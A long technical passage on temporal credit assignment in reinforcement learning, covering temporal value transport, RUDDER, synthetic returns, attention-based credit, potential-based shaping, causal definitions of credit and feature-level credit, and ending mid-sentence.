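An external memory is a table that the agent fills during an episode and clears before the next one. Each row is a list of numbers that summarises one time step. To read from the table, the agent's network produces another list of the same length, which we call a query. (The paper calls it a read key, which is easy to confuse with the key that opens the door.) The network compares the query with the row for each earlier step t and gets a similarity c(t) between −1 and 1. It then turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

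w(t) = exp(β·c(t)) / Σₖ exp(β·c(k))

The agent reads the rows by averaging them with weights w, an operation called attention. The network also sets the read strength β, which controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match.

Suppose the table holds eight steps, and the query has a similarity of 0.9 with step 1 and 0.1 with each of the others. At a read strength of 10, step 1 gets 99.8 per cent of the weight. At a read strength of 2, it gets 41 per cent, and each of the other steps gets about 8 per cent.

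The agent learns which memory rows to read without labels. Training adjusts the queries and read strengths, along with the rest of the network, so that the agent predicts its return better and chooses better actions. Hung and colleagues built such an agent, the Reconstructive Memory Agent (RMA). It also learns to reconstruct each image, action and reward from its summary of the step, which keeps details in memory that may matter later.

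The first experiment tested the RMA without TVT on Passive Visual Match. In this task, the agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and then picks the same colour out of four. The right choice earns 10 points and a wrong one earns 1, so guessing earns 3.25 on average. The RMA learned to choose correctly. An agent with an LSTM but no table did no better than chance, and an agent with a table but no reconstruction training did worse than the RMA. At the start of the final phase, more than 500 steps into the episode, the RMA's attention focused on the first few steps, when the square was in view.

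This task requires memory but no long-range credit assignment, because the agent sees the square whatever it does. TVT is meant for tasks in which the agent has to do something early to get a reward much later.

### How the value travels

After the agent has finished an episode, the algorithm changes the recorded rewards as follows:

1. It discards every lookup whose largest weight falls on a recent step, meaning one within the last 1/(1 − γ) steps.
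2. It finds each stretch of steps in which the read strength stays at or above a threshold, and keeps only the strongest lookup in that stretch.
3. For each remaining lookup, it adds a scaled copy of the agent's value estimate to the rewards of earlier steps, in proportion to their attention weights.

If a lookup happens at step t′, the change for each earlier step t is

rₜ ← rₜ + α·w(t)·V(sₜ′₊₁), provided that t < t′ − 1/(1 − γ)

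Here α is the scaling factor, not the step size of the TD rule. The algorithm uses the value estimate from step t′ + 1 because it is the first one that can draw on what the agent has just read. The agent then learns from the changed rewards with generalized advantage estimation. (The equation printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the text and the pseudocode agree on the version given here.)

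Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) give the settings in the preprint of the same title. The threshold is a read strength of 2. The discount factor is always 0.96 for TVT, so the rule excludes the last 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. The scaling factor is 0.9, so value shrinks slightly each time it is passed back. A very small penalty on read strengths above the threshold discourages unnecessary reads. The agent makes three reads at every step, and each can send value back independently.

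Temporal value transport excludes recent steps because ordinary discounted learning already carries rewards back over short distances. The threshold is meant to select strong lookups, but a read strength of 2 does not guarantee a sharp lookup, as the 41 per cent figure above shows.

### Sending the door's value to the key

Suppose the agent can't see at the door whether it has the key, so it has to check its memory. It does so at step 9, with all of its attention on step 1. The value estimate for step 10, just before the door either gives a reward or doesn't, is 9 with the key and 1 without it. With a scaling factor of 0.9, TVT adds 8.1 to the reward for taking the key or 0.9 to the reward for leaving it, and adds nothing to the rewards during the walk.

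The average of these two amounts is 4.5, so relative to the average, taking the key gets a credit of +3.6 and leaving it gets −3.6. The ideal credits are +4 and −4. The discount factor has to be lower than 0.96 here, because at 0.96 the rule would exclude the last 25 steps and block every transfer in a ten-step episode. With γ = 0.8, it excludes only five steps, so the value can be transferred. Ordinary discounted learning then adds about 0.5 in each direction. Without discounting, it would add the full 4 again, and the choice would get nearly twice the ideal credit.

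TVT removes most of the luck from the credit. The agent estimates value before the door opens, so if it leaves the key and the door gives a reward anyway, TVT still credits the choice with only 0.9. Discounting also reduces the noise from apples. On a walk with 800 apple steps, they add a variance of 200 to the undiscounted return, but only about 3 to the discounted return with γ = 0.96. The transported value still differs by 7.2 between taking and leaving the key, however long the walk is.

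But TVT sends back a predicted value, so it also sends back any error in the prediction. If the agent overestimates the value at the door with the key as 12, taking the key is credited with 10.8. If its estimate does not yet depend on the key and is 5 in both cases, taking the key and leaving it are both credited with 4.5, and the agent learns nothing about which is better. TVT has no counterpart to RUDDER's final correction, and even accurate estimates change the total reward, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same.

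Blurred attention also weakens the credit. With the similarities given earlier and a read strength of 2, taking the key would get about 3.4 instead of 8.1, and steps 2 and 3 would get about 0.7 each.

### Experiments with long distractions

Hung and colleagues tested TVT in three-dimensional mazes. The agent's actions in the first phase earn no immediate reward. In the second phase it collects apples, and at the end it can earn a reward that depends on what it did in the first phase. The standard apple phase lasts 30 seconds, or 450 steps. Its apples are worth 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25, while the final choice is often worth only 10. They compared TVT with the RMA without TVT, the LSTM agent, and the agent with a table but no reconstruction training. Each result comes from five training runs.

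| Task | What the agent must do early | Distraction | With TVT | Without TVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Visual Match | Find a coloured square in a two-room maze | 30 s | Solved | About 4.5 points at best, where guessing earns 3.25 |
| Key-to-Door | Pick up a key | 30 s | Solved | Did not pick up the key reliably |
| Key-to-Door-to-Match | Pick up a key, then use it to see a square behind a door | 15 s, twice | Solved | Final choice no better than chance |
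| Latent Information Acquisition | Touch three objects to find out which are good | 30 s | Usually touched all three | The RMA touched about one |

In Active Visual Match, TVT learned faster than the RMA even when the apples gave no reward. It also learned the task when the distraction lasted 60 seconds.

Key-to-Door helps separate TVT's contribution from that of memory. An LSTM agent with almost no discounting and no memory table could learn to fetch the key when the apples' total value varied little, but it did worse as Hung and colleagues raised the variance of that total from 25 to about 350. At the start of the episode, the variance of TVT's return was nearly a hundred times smaller than that of the undiscounted return.

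Walking to the door is always right in this task, so the agent does not need its memory to choose an action and reads it only to predict its return. According to Hung and colleagues, the agent first picks up the key by accident in a few episodes. It then learns, on reaching the door, to read its memories of the first phase to predict whether the door will give a reward. These reads trigger TVT, which rewards picking up the key. In Active Visual Match, the read strength similarly reached the threshold before the agent reliably earned the final reward.

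Key-to-Door-to-Match requires value to travel back twice, first from the final choice to the sight of the square, then from there to the key. With a scaling factor of 0.9, exact estimates and sharp attention, a 10-point reward would become 9 points at the square and 8.1 at the key. The agent's value estimates did rise by similar amounts in both early phases.

TVT also works when every outcome is a loss. In a task where the final outcome was −1 with a red key, −10 with a blue key and −20 with neither, it learned to take the red key. All the transported values were negative, but the red key's was the least negative.

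In Latent Information Acquisition, touching a good object in the final phase earns 20 points, and touching a bad one loses 10. The agents without TVT touched every object and averaged 15 points. An agent that touched only the good ones would average 30. The agent with TVT learned to go around the room touching objects in the first phase, although this earned nothing then.

TVT doesn't solve exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent must find a long sequence of moves by chance before it sees any reward, no lookup triggered a transfer.

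### Other ways to jump across time

*Sparse attentive backtracking* (Ke and colleagues, 2018) also uses attention to skip the steps in between, but it sends back error gradients instead of value. According to Hung and colleagues, it works in supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers instead of rewards. Attention over the network's past states determines where backpropagation sends the gradients. They change how the network represents the remembered moment, but Hung and colleagues point out that they alone would not train an agent's choice of actions, which is why TVT changes the rewards.

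SECRET, by Ferret and colleagues, trains a separate model to predict whether a reward will be positive or negative. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that SECRET uses this model's attention weights to add rewards when an agent learns a new task. SECRET adds them by reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, while TVT does not guarantee this.

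Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replaced attention with a regression. At each step, a network predicts the present reward from the present state and from every earlier state in the episode:

predicted rₜ = g(sₜ)·[c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)] + b(sₜ)

The term b(sₜ) is the part that the present state explains. Each c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state, and the gate g(sₜ), between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter at this point. Once the network has learned these functions, the agent receives c(s), the "synthetic return", as an extra reward as soon as it enters state s.

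In the key-and-door example, b can predict each apple's reward when the apple is in view, so the gate can stay closed on the walk. The gate opens at the door, where the best fit has b = 5, with c = +4 for having just taken the key and −4 for having just left it, or any other values with the same difference of 8. The agent gets this credit immediately at step 1, so it doesn't need to be passed back step by step through the walk.

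Raposo and colleagues criticise TVT because it can't divide a reward among several causes. In their delayed version of Catch, a simple game, the agent tries to catch 20 balls and learns only at the end how many it caught, so each catch accounts for only part of the reward. They also object that TVT needs the earlier and later moments to fall within the same stretch of training data, which is impractical when delays are very long. The function c avoids this second problem because it doesn't take the later state as an input.

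With synthetic returns, the agent learned to catch all 20 balls. The same agent without them averaged 13 after more than three times as much training. In a small key-and-door task with 60 steps of apple collecting, the synthetic return spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero afterwards. The agent also reached human performance in fewer than 1.5 billion steps on Skiing, an Atari game that gives all its penalties at the end. Agent57, the previous best, needed 43.5 billion. But the Skiing results come from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report that results varied widely between runs and were sensitive to settings.

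They also acknowledge that when several earlier states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit. If the agent can see the key in its hand throughout the walk, the regression can spread the 8 points over all those steps. Additive return decomposition methods can do the same.

| Method | What selects the earlier moment | What that part is trained for | What goes back |
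|---|---|---|---|
| TVT | Attention over the agent's memory | Memory: predicting value and choosing actions | A value estimate |
| Sparse attentive backtracking | Attention over a network's past states | Prediction: giving correct answers | An error gradient |
| SECRET | Attention in a separate model | Prediction: the sign of the reward | Extra reward in a new task |
| Synthetic returns | A regression, without attention | Prediction: dividing the present reward among past states | An estimated contribution |

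All three attention mechanisms are trained for something other than assigning credit, and the method assumes that their weights will also show what deserves credit. The regression comes closest, because it estimates contributions to reward, but it learns which states predict a reward rather than which ones cause it.

### Remembering without assigning credit

If good memory were enough for good credit assignment, agents built on transformers should do well at both. The layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, use attention to combine information from all the earlier steps they are given. *Decision Transformer* (2021) suggests that attention lets a layer assign "credit" by linking states with returns when their queries and keys match.

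In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) distinguished memory from credit assignment. They define a task's memory length as how far back an agent must look to predict the next reward or observation as well as possible. The task's credit assignment length is the number of future rewards the agent must add up before the best action has a higher total than the others. In the key-and-door example, the credit assignment length is 10, because both choices earn the same on average until the door. The memory length is also 10 if the key is out of sight, but only 1 if the agent can see it.

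They then built two mazes that differ by one step. Each is a long corridor with a fork at the end, and a sign shows which branch leads to the goal. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign and only has to remember it, since any wasted step brings a small immediate penalty. In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start. The agent must first move away from the fork to read it, and that move makes no difference to its reward until the end.

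Transformer agents solved the passive maze at every length tested, up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both kinds failed at 250 steps. The transformers had enough memory for this length and reached the fork, so Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle. Both kinds of agent also struggled at 250 steps in a key-and-door task.

Transformers did help at moderate delays of about 100 steps. Adding layers improved results up to that range but not beyond it, and four layers were no better than two. These were small networks that learned by ordinary TD methods. The results don't contradict the claim in *Decision Transformer*, whose agent learns from stored episodes to choose actions that fit a desired return. They don't test TVT either, but they show why an agent might need something like it. Attention can reach back 250 steps in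 one jump, while an ordinary TD rule still passes value back through all the steps in between.

### When the agent looks up the wrong thing

TVT links memory to credit assignment, but it assumes that whatever the agent looks up helped bring about the reward. An agent looks things up to predict or to act, and something that helps it predict a reward may not have caused that reward.

Suppose that at step 1 the agent can either take an apple worth 1 or read a notice showing what reward the door will give today. The notice doesn't affect that reward, which averages 5. At the door, the agent looks up the notice in memory to predict the reward, and TVT adds an average of 4.5 to the reward at the step where it read the notice. The agent will learn to read the notice instead of taking the apple, even though the information can't help it earn more.

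TVT can also fail to credit an action that led to the reward. If the agent at the door can see the key in its hand, it can predict the reward without reading from memory, so nothing triggers TVT. RUDDER's explaining away has the same cause, and synthetic returns are vulnerable too, because b(sₜ) can then account for the whole reward.

Hung and colleagues tested whether unnecessary transfers hurt performance on three tasks that ordinary discounted learning handles well. TVT matched the RMA at collecting mushrooms in a landscape and did slightly worse at repeatedly finding a hidden goal. It fell behind most clearly on a task where the agent has to remember which direction goes with each picture, which makes memory useful but not long-range credit. There, TVT learned more slowly than the RMA and ended with a lower score, though it still beat the other two agents.

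A small miss matters less if the lookup lands after the action. If the agent took the key at step 1 but looks up step 3, ordinary learning can carry the reward back the remaining two steps. A lookup that lands before the agent took the key can't reinforce taking it, because the reward comes before the action.

Researchers in language processing have had a similar argument about whether attention explains a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance. They also constructed very different weights that gave almost the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that these alternative weights don't show that the learned ones are meaningless, and that whether attention explains an output depends on what counts as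 an explanation.

The dispute has practical consequences for TVT. If two rows of the table support the same prediction, training doesn't favor either, but the transported reward goes to whichever one the agent happens to read. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a transformer to divide an episode's reward among its steps and uses attention only to interpret the result. Misleading attention weights would confuse the researcher there, but in TVT they change what the agent learns. Anyone who could make a TVT agent recall a chosen memory could therefore influence which moment gets the credit.

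### Attention as credit for tokens

Attention weights are an attractive source of credit for language models because the model already computes them. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes ABC, which uses attention to redistribute the reward for an answer without the additional predictive model that most redistribution methods require.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) applies the idea to GRPO to make its credit less uniform. After the model has written its answers, the method runs them through the model again and averages the attention maps from the middle third of the model's layers. It uses the averaged maps to trace how information flows towards the final answer and to pick out the "high-flow" tokens. Training then multiplies the advantage of those tokens by a larger factor. The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

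TVT sends back an estimate that depends on what the agent remembers, so taking the key and leaving it receive different amounts of credit. But the high-flow factor only makes the existing advantage larger, and the attention map behind it shows which tokens the model used, not whether they helped. In a correct answer, every high-flow token is therefore reinforced more, including any mistake that the model later corrected. In a wrong answer, they are all penalized more, including the correct steps that the final error was built on.

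A more direct test estimates values by sampling new continuations, as in VinePPO, which Zhang describes. Comparing the values before and after a high-flow token would show whether the token changed the chance of success. But if the model succeeds about half the time and a token shifts that chance by 10 percentage points, it takes about 200 continuations on each side for the shift to be twice its standard error. Zhang adds that feeding the text back in may not restore the model's exact internal state, so researchers should also measure how much the result varies when they restart repeatedly from the same text.

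## Whether redistributed credit is correct

With perfect estimates, TD learning, RUDDER and hindsight credit assignment all assign an average credit of +4 to taking the key, and temporal value transport (TVT) comes close. But researchers haven't agreed on what the correct credit would be. In their 2023 survey, Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit as a function that takes a situation, an action and a goal and returns a measure of the action's influence. Assigning credit then means learning that function from experience, for whichever measure the researcher has chosen. Many papers refer to "optimal" credit, but the survey found no formal definition of it.

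Credit can be correct in three senses. The first is that it equals the advantage on average. The second, which is weaker, is that redistributing rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. The third is that credit measures what an action caused. The table compares the methods on the first two.

| Method | With perfect estimates | Is the best policy protected? | What biases the credit when estimates are imperfect |
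|---|---|---|---|
| TD(λ) and n-step returns | Average credit equals the advantage | The rewards don't change | Wrong value estimates, unless the agent uses the full return |
| Return decomposition (RUDDER) | Average new rewards differ between actions by exactly the difference in their values | Yes, even with poor predictions | Predictions that change at the wrong step |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Average credit equals the advantage | The rewards don't change | Errors in the hindsight distribution, which grow when the formula divides by a small probability |
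| Temporal value transport | No general guarantee | No | Wrong value estimates, blurred attention, and lookups of the wrong moment |

### Potential-based shaping

RUDDER's protection is related to earlier work on reward shaping, the common practice of adding small rewards along the way to help an agent learn. These added rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to the form of the added reward, and identified a form that avoids them.

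The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back, so riding in a loop earns nothing. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

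[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀ·Φ(end) − Φ(s₁)

The potentials in between cancel, as the value estimates did in the sum of TD errors. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₁) remains. The agent can't affect this term because it depends only on where the episode starts. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

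Suppose the agent now loses 10 points for taking the key. Taking it is worth 13 − 10 = 3 and leaving it is worth 5, so the agent should leave it. A plain bonus of 6 for taking the key would raise the value of taking it to 9, and the agent would wrongly take it. If the designer instead gives a potential of 6 to every state in which the agent holds the key, the agent gains 6 at step 1 and loses 6 when the episode ends, so taking the key is still worth 3.

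*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of change except rescaling the rewards may make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. For instance, the plain bonus of 6 would do no harm if taking the key carried no penalty, because taking it would already be the better choice.

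If the potential equals the true value function, the shaped reward at each step is the exact TD error, which is also RUDDER's ideal reward. When all reward comes at the end, RUDDER's running prediction acts as a potential that depends on the whole history so far. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is a special case of reward redistribution. They point out that shaping usually leaves some of the delay, because it keeps the original reward and uses a fixed potential. Removing all of the delay would require the exact value function, which the agent doesn't have yet.

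Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the protection differently. An agent whose initial action values are set from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards instead. A poor potential, like a poor first guess, may therefore slow learning, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to maximise.

Rewards fitted by least squares have this protection only if they preserve each policy's expected return, up to a constant. TVT lacks it because it adds value to an earlier step and never subtracts it later. If taking the key reduces reward by 10, then with the settings used earlier, one sharp lookup adds 8.1 for taking the key and 0.9 for leaving it, and the agent still correctly leaves it. But if two of TVT's three reads focus on step 1, these amounts double to 16.2 and 1.8. Taking the key then looks about 5.5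 points better than leaving it, when it is actually 2 points worse. Subtracting the same amounts at the time of the lookup would restore the original total, at least without discounting.

### A harmless turn before the key

Credit can match the advantage exactly and still go to an action that does nothing by itself. Suppose the agent first turns left or right, each with probability 1/2, and then reaches the same room with the same free key. The turn doesn't affect the key, the apples or the door. But the agent has developed a habit of taking the key 80 per cent of the time after a left turn and 20 per cent of the time after a right turn. The expected returns are

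- after a left turn: 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.4
- after a right turn: 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.6

The average return is 9, so turning left gets a credit of +2.4 and turning right gets −2.4. With perfect estimates, TD learning and RUDDER both give these numbers, because the expected return changes from 9 to 11.4 after a left turn and to 6.6 after a right turn. Hindsight gives the same credits. When the door gives a reward, the probability that the agent turned left is 0.74, and the door's average reward is 5, so the credit for turning left is (0.74 / 0.5 − 1) × 5 = +2.4. TVT's lookup may go straight to the key, but ordinary learning then carries the key's reward back one step and gives the left turn about +2.

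The habit also changes the credit for taking the key, which is 13 − 11.4 = +1.6 after a left turn and 13 − 6.6 = +6.4 after a right turn. In both cases, the credits for the turn and the key add up to +4. Once the agent takes the key every time, both turns lead to an expected return of 13, so turning left no longer gets any credit.

The +2.4 is correct for the present policy. If the agent turned left in 60 per cent of episodes instead of 50 and otherwise behaved the same, its expected return would rise by 0.48. If it couldn't change its behaviour at the key, it would do best to turn left every time. But the +2.4 is misleading about the environment, because neither turn has an advantage once the agent always takes the key. The credit can also leave a lasting preference for turning left, since it pushes the agent that way while it is still learning to take the key, and nothing pushes it back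 afterwards.

Credit for an action often has to depend on later behaviour. As Pignatelli and colleagues note, picking up a key isn't meaningful if the policy doesn't then open the door. Deciding which later behaviour should count is difficult.

### What a causal definition would say

One causal definition compares forcing the agent to take an action with letting it follow its policy. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, when the agent can see the full state, the causal effect of an action on the return is

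E[G | s, a] − E[G | s]

This is the advantage. By this definition, turning left causes a gain of 2.4 points through the agent's own later choice.

The answer changes if we hold fixed whether the agent later takes the key. Both turns then lead to 13 if it takes the key and 5 if it doesn't, so the turn has no direct effect, while taking the key still adds 8. This definition fits the intuition that the turn is harmless, but it can miss actions that work only through later ones. For example, if the agent had to open the door itself and we held its later actions fixed at never opening it, the key would have no effect.

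A third definition assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on. Q-learning tries to estimate values under this assumption. Both turns are then worth 13, and leaving the key is 8 points worse than taking it, regardless of the agent's current policy. But these values can mislead an agent that doesn't yet act well. For example, a narrow path along a cliff may be the best route for an agent that never stumbles, but a bad one for an agent that still does.

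Other measures don't settle the question. Arumugam and colleagues proposed the information measure that the survey uses for density in 2021. It is also a recognised, though limited, measure of causal influence, but Pignatelli and colleagues found no experiments that support using it to measure credit. With the 80/20 habit, knowing the turn gives about 0.17 bits of information about the return, so this measure also credits the turn. Counterfactual methods keep the turn's credit too, because they filter out only later events that are independent of the action, and here the choice at the key depends on the turn.

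The best definition of credit depends on its use. The advantage is the right quantity for slightly improving the current policy, because the policy gradient is built from it. A measure of how the environment works would be more useful for transferring credit to a new task, but Pignatelli and colleagues found little work connecting credit assignment with the formal study of causality.

### Small samples, old estimates and missing successes

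A predictor trained on few episodes can find patterns that aren't there. For example, a light might flicker during ten of the agent's first 20 episodes and have no effect on the reward. The difference between the average returns with and without the flicker will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the agent observes 100 unrelated features like this, the largest chance difference will typically be about 6 points, close to the key's true effect of 8. A flexible network can fit these chance differences and then reward the agent for seeing a light flicker. Testing the predictor on episodes it wasn't trained on would expose the error.

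Estimates also go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the agent now always takes the key, but RUDDER's predictor still reflects the 80/20 habit. It gives a left turn +2.4 and the key +1.6, or a right turn −2.4 and the key +6.4. Both routes total +4, so the best policy is unchanged, and an agent that adds up its later rewards values the two turns equally. But RUDDER's fastest learning method uses only the immediate reward, which wrongly makes turning left seem 4.8 points better.

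An outdated hindsight distribution, the problem in Schubert's experiments, can do more damage. It still gives a probability of 0.74 that the agent turned left when the door gives a reward, although the correct figure is now 0.5. The door's reward now averages 9, so the left turn's credit is 0.48 × 9, or about +4.3. The error has grown because the agent has improved. Subtracting the door's new average reward would cancel the error on average.

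Value functions have the same weakness because their input usually contains no information about the policy. Pignatelli and colleagues cite Schaul and colleagues (2022), who found that in Atari games the value gap between actions changed sharply even while the agent's returns stayed constant. Giving the value function a description of the policy as an extra input could let its estimates change as soon as the policy does, but this requires a way to represent a whole neural network as input to another.

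Rare successes may be missing from the data. If the agent takes the key in 1 per cent of episodes, it has a 37 per cent chance of never taking it in 100 episodes. RUDDER therefore stores episodes with unexpected delayed rewards in a "lessons replay buffer" and trains more often on those it predicts badly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also suggest adding episodes played by human experts. The survey reports large improvements from two other methods that replay successful episodes more often.

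However, replaying surprising episodes more often can distort the credit. In the key-and-door example, an episode is surprising if the door gives a reward without the key or gives none with it. A predictor trained on these episodes three times as often as on the others estimates that the probability of reward is 0.75 with the key and 0.25 without it, so the estimated effect of the key falls from 8 points to 5. RUDDER's final correction restores the missing 3 points, but assigns them at the door, long after the choice.

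### How researchers test credit

The most direct test uses a task in which the researcher already knows which actions cause the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues recommend Triggers, a family of small grid worlds in which rewards are negative until the agent has activated every switch and positive afterwards. A good method should credit the steps at which the agent activates the switches. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, some moves permanently trap a box against the walls, so researchers can check whether a method attributes the failure to those moves.

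Another test is to replace an action and rerun the rest of the episode. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and according to the survey, researchers seldom do it. In the key-and-door example, about 88 runs with the key and 88 without it would be enough to measure the gap of 8 with a standard error of 0.5. For the turn, the experimenter must first decide whether to force only the turn, which gives a gap of 4.8 between left and right, or also the choice at the key, which gives a gap of zero. With enough extra computation, researchers can use the same kind of simulation to estimate the advantages accurately and compare them with a method's credit at each step.

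Tests should also vary the delay and the amount of distraction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a grid world with a bomb that explodes at the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the bomb and tries to defuse it has an even chance of earning 1,000 points at the end. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away a small reward. RUDDER learned this task faster than TD and Monte Carlo methods at every delay tested. But a longer delay also meant more steps with distracting rewards, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of delay and distraction.

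The key-and-door example can separate the effects of delay and noise. Adding 792 empty steps to the walk lengthens the delay without adding noise. Keeping the original eight apple steps but making each apple worth 10 adds noise without lengthening the delay. The total variance from the apples is then 200, the same as for 800 apples worth 1 each. One-step TD learning would have difficulty mainly with the longer delay, and Monte Carlo learning mainly with the added noise.

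Researchers can measure credit while the agent trains or on a fixed set of episodes. Measuring it during training shows whether the credit stays accurate as the policy changes, but the agent may never reach the outcomes for which good credit matters most. A fixed set can include those outcomes and removes most of the influence of exploration. However, an advantage is defined for one policy, so episodes from a different policy may give the wrong standard of comparison. Pignatelli and colleagues ask researchers who propose new methods to state which measure of influence they chose, why, how the method learns it and how they tested it. They also call for shared benchmarks and a public record of results for existing methods, because a new method can look better than it is when compared with an older one run with poor settings.

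### Why a higher score isn't enough

Most papers on credit assignment report the agent's return. But according to Pignatelli and colleagues, a higher return can also come from better exploration, more stable training, a better internal representation of the task, or luck. For example, H-DICE often scored higher than PPO, even though it assigned equal blame to the fatal left turn and the safe right turn in the square examined.

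Wrong credit can also go unnoticed because it doesn't lower the score. An agent that always takes the key earns 13 on average, the most possible, even if its predictor still gives +2.4 for turning left. Conversely, better credit may barely change the score. In the mazes used to test TVT, the apples were worth far more than the final choice, so the total return was a poor measure of whether the agent had learned that choice. The success rate on the final choice is a clearer measure, although exploration and luck affect it too.

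Low error in the value estimates can be just as misleading. Suppose there are no apples, the door gives a reward only if the agent has the key, and the agent never takes the key. A value function that predicts zero everywhere will match every return the agent sees, even though the agent has learned nothing about the key.

Pignatelli and colleagues consider it generally safe to attribute a statistically significant improvement in score to better credit assignment if the two algorithms compared differ only in how they assign credit. But a method that redistributes rewards also changes their size and variance, which can make training more stable regardless of which steps receive the rewards. One control would be to assign the same redistributed rewards to randomly chosen steps in each episode. If the score rose just as much, the placement of the credit couldn't explain the improvement.

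## What inside the agent receives the credit

Even when a method gives the right moment the right amount of credit, it does not determine which of the patterns active at that moment gains value. In the key-and-door example, the value could attach to "key" or to "yellow", and the result affects what the agent will pursue in new situations.

### Credit for active features

A linear value function, which is a weighted sum of features, shows most clearly where the credit goes:

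V(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + w₂·φ₂(s) + …

Here φᵢ(s) measures how active feature i is in state s, for instance 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. A small change in the weight wᵢ changes the estimate by φᵢ(s) times as much. To reduce the squared error between the estimate and its target, the agent therefore moves each weight in proportion to that feature's activity. If the target is the reward plus the next value estimate, and we hold it fixed during the update, the error is the TD error δₜ and the rule is

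wᵢ ← wᵢ + α·δₜ·φᵢ(sₜ)

The step size α and the error δₜ are the same for every feature. Only the activity φᵢ differs, so an inactive feature gets no credit, and a feature twice as active as another gets twice as much. The rule has no term for whether a feature contributed to the reward.

With eligibility traces, which the agent now keeps for features instead of states, the rule becomes:

- zᵢ ← γλ·zᵢ + φᵢ(sₜ)
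- wᵢ ← wᵢ + α·δₜ·zᵢ

Credit then goes to every feature that is active now or was active recently.

### Helping and praise

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 while two features are active, "helping someone" and "being praised". The episode ends there, and both weights start at zero. With a step size of 0.1, the first TD error is 1, so each weight rises to 0.1. The second time, the estimate is 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so each weight rises to 0.18. Both weights reach about 0.45 after ten rewards and settle at 0.5.

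Weights of 1 for helping and 0 for praise, or the reverse, would predict the reward just as well. The even split comes only from equal starting weights and equal activity. If praise is twice as active as helping, its weight grows twice as fast and also counts for twice as much in the estimate, so praise ends up contributing 0.8 of the predicted reward and helping 0.2. Animals show a similar effect, called overshadowing. When two cues appear together before food, the more noticeable one gains more control over the animal's behaviour (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

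Earlier learning can prevent a feature from getting any share of the credit. If the agent has learned that praise predicts a reward of 1, the weight for praise is 1. When helping and praise then occur together, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so helping gains no weight, however often this happens.

Psychologists call this blocking. Leon Kamin discovered it by training rats on one cue until they had learned it fully, then adding a second cue. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, even though it always came just before the outcome. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, this ruled out the theory that closeness in time is enough for learning. The Rescorla–Wagner model explained the result by making learning depend on the difference between the outcome and the combined prediction of all the cues present. Its rule is essentially the linear update above, applied to whole trials instead of time steps.

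Later experimenters found that changing the outcome could restore learning about the second cue. In the example, raising the reward from 1 to 2 creates a new error of 1, which the two active features share.

| History | Final weight of helping | Final weight of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Both start at zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Praise already predicts the reward | 0 | 1 |
| Helping already predicts the reward | 1 | 0 |
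| Praise already predicts a reward of 1, which then rises to 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agents in the first three rows make the same prediction whenever helping and praise occur together, but their predictions differ when only one occurs. The agent in the second row assigns no value to helping when nobody is watching and full value to being praised for nothing, and the agent in the third row does the reverse.

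Now suppose the agent helps someone five steps before the praise and the reward arrive. If the trace keeps 0.9 of its strength at each step, it has fallen to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, when the reward comes. So if learning starts from zero, the first update for helping is about 0.59 times the update for praise.

The delay also matters when praise already predicts the reward. Praise blocks helping from gaining value when the two coincide, but helping can gain value when praise follows it. In the delayed case, the agent's estimate jumps from 0 to 1 when the praise begins. This jump is a positive TD error, and the trace passes part of it back to helping. With γ = 1, λ = 0.9 and no other active features in between, helping settles at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. (The exponent is 4 because the jump comes one step before the reward.) Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains value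 by coming before another cue that already has it.

### When the features are learned too

In a deep network, the earlier layers compute the features, and training changes those layers as well as the final weights. A parameter θ in an earlier layer changes by α·δₜ times its effect on the value estimate, which is

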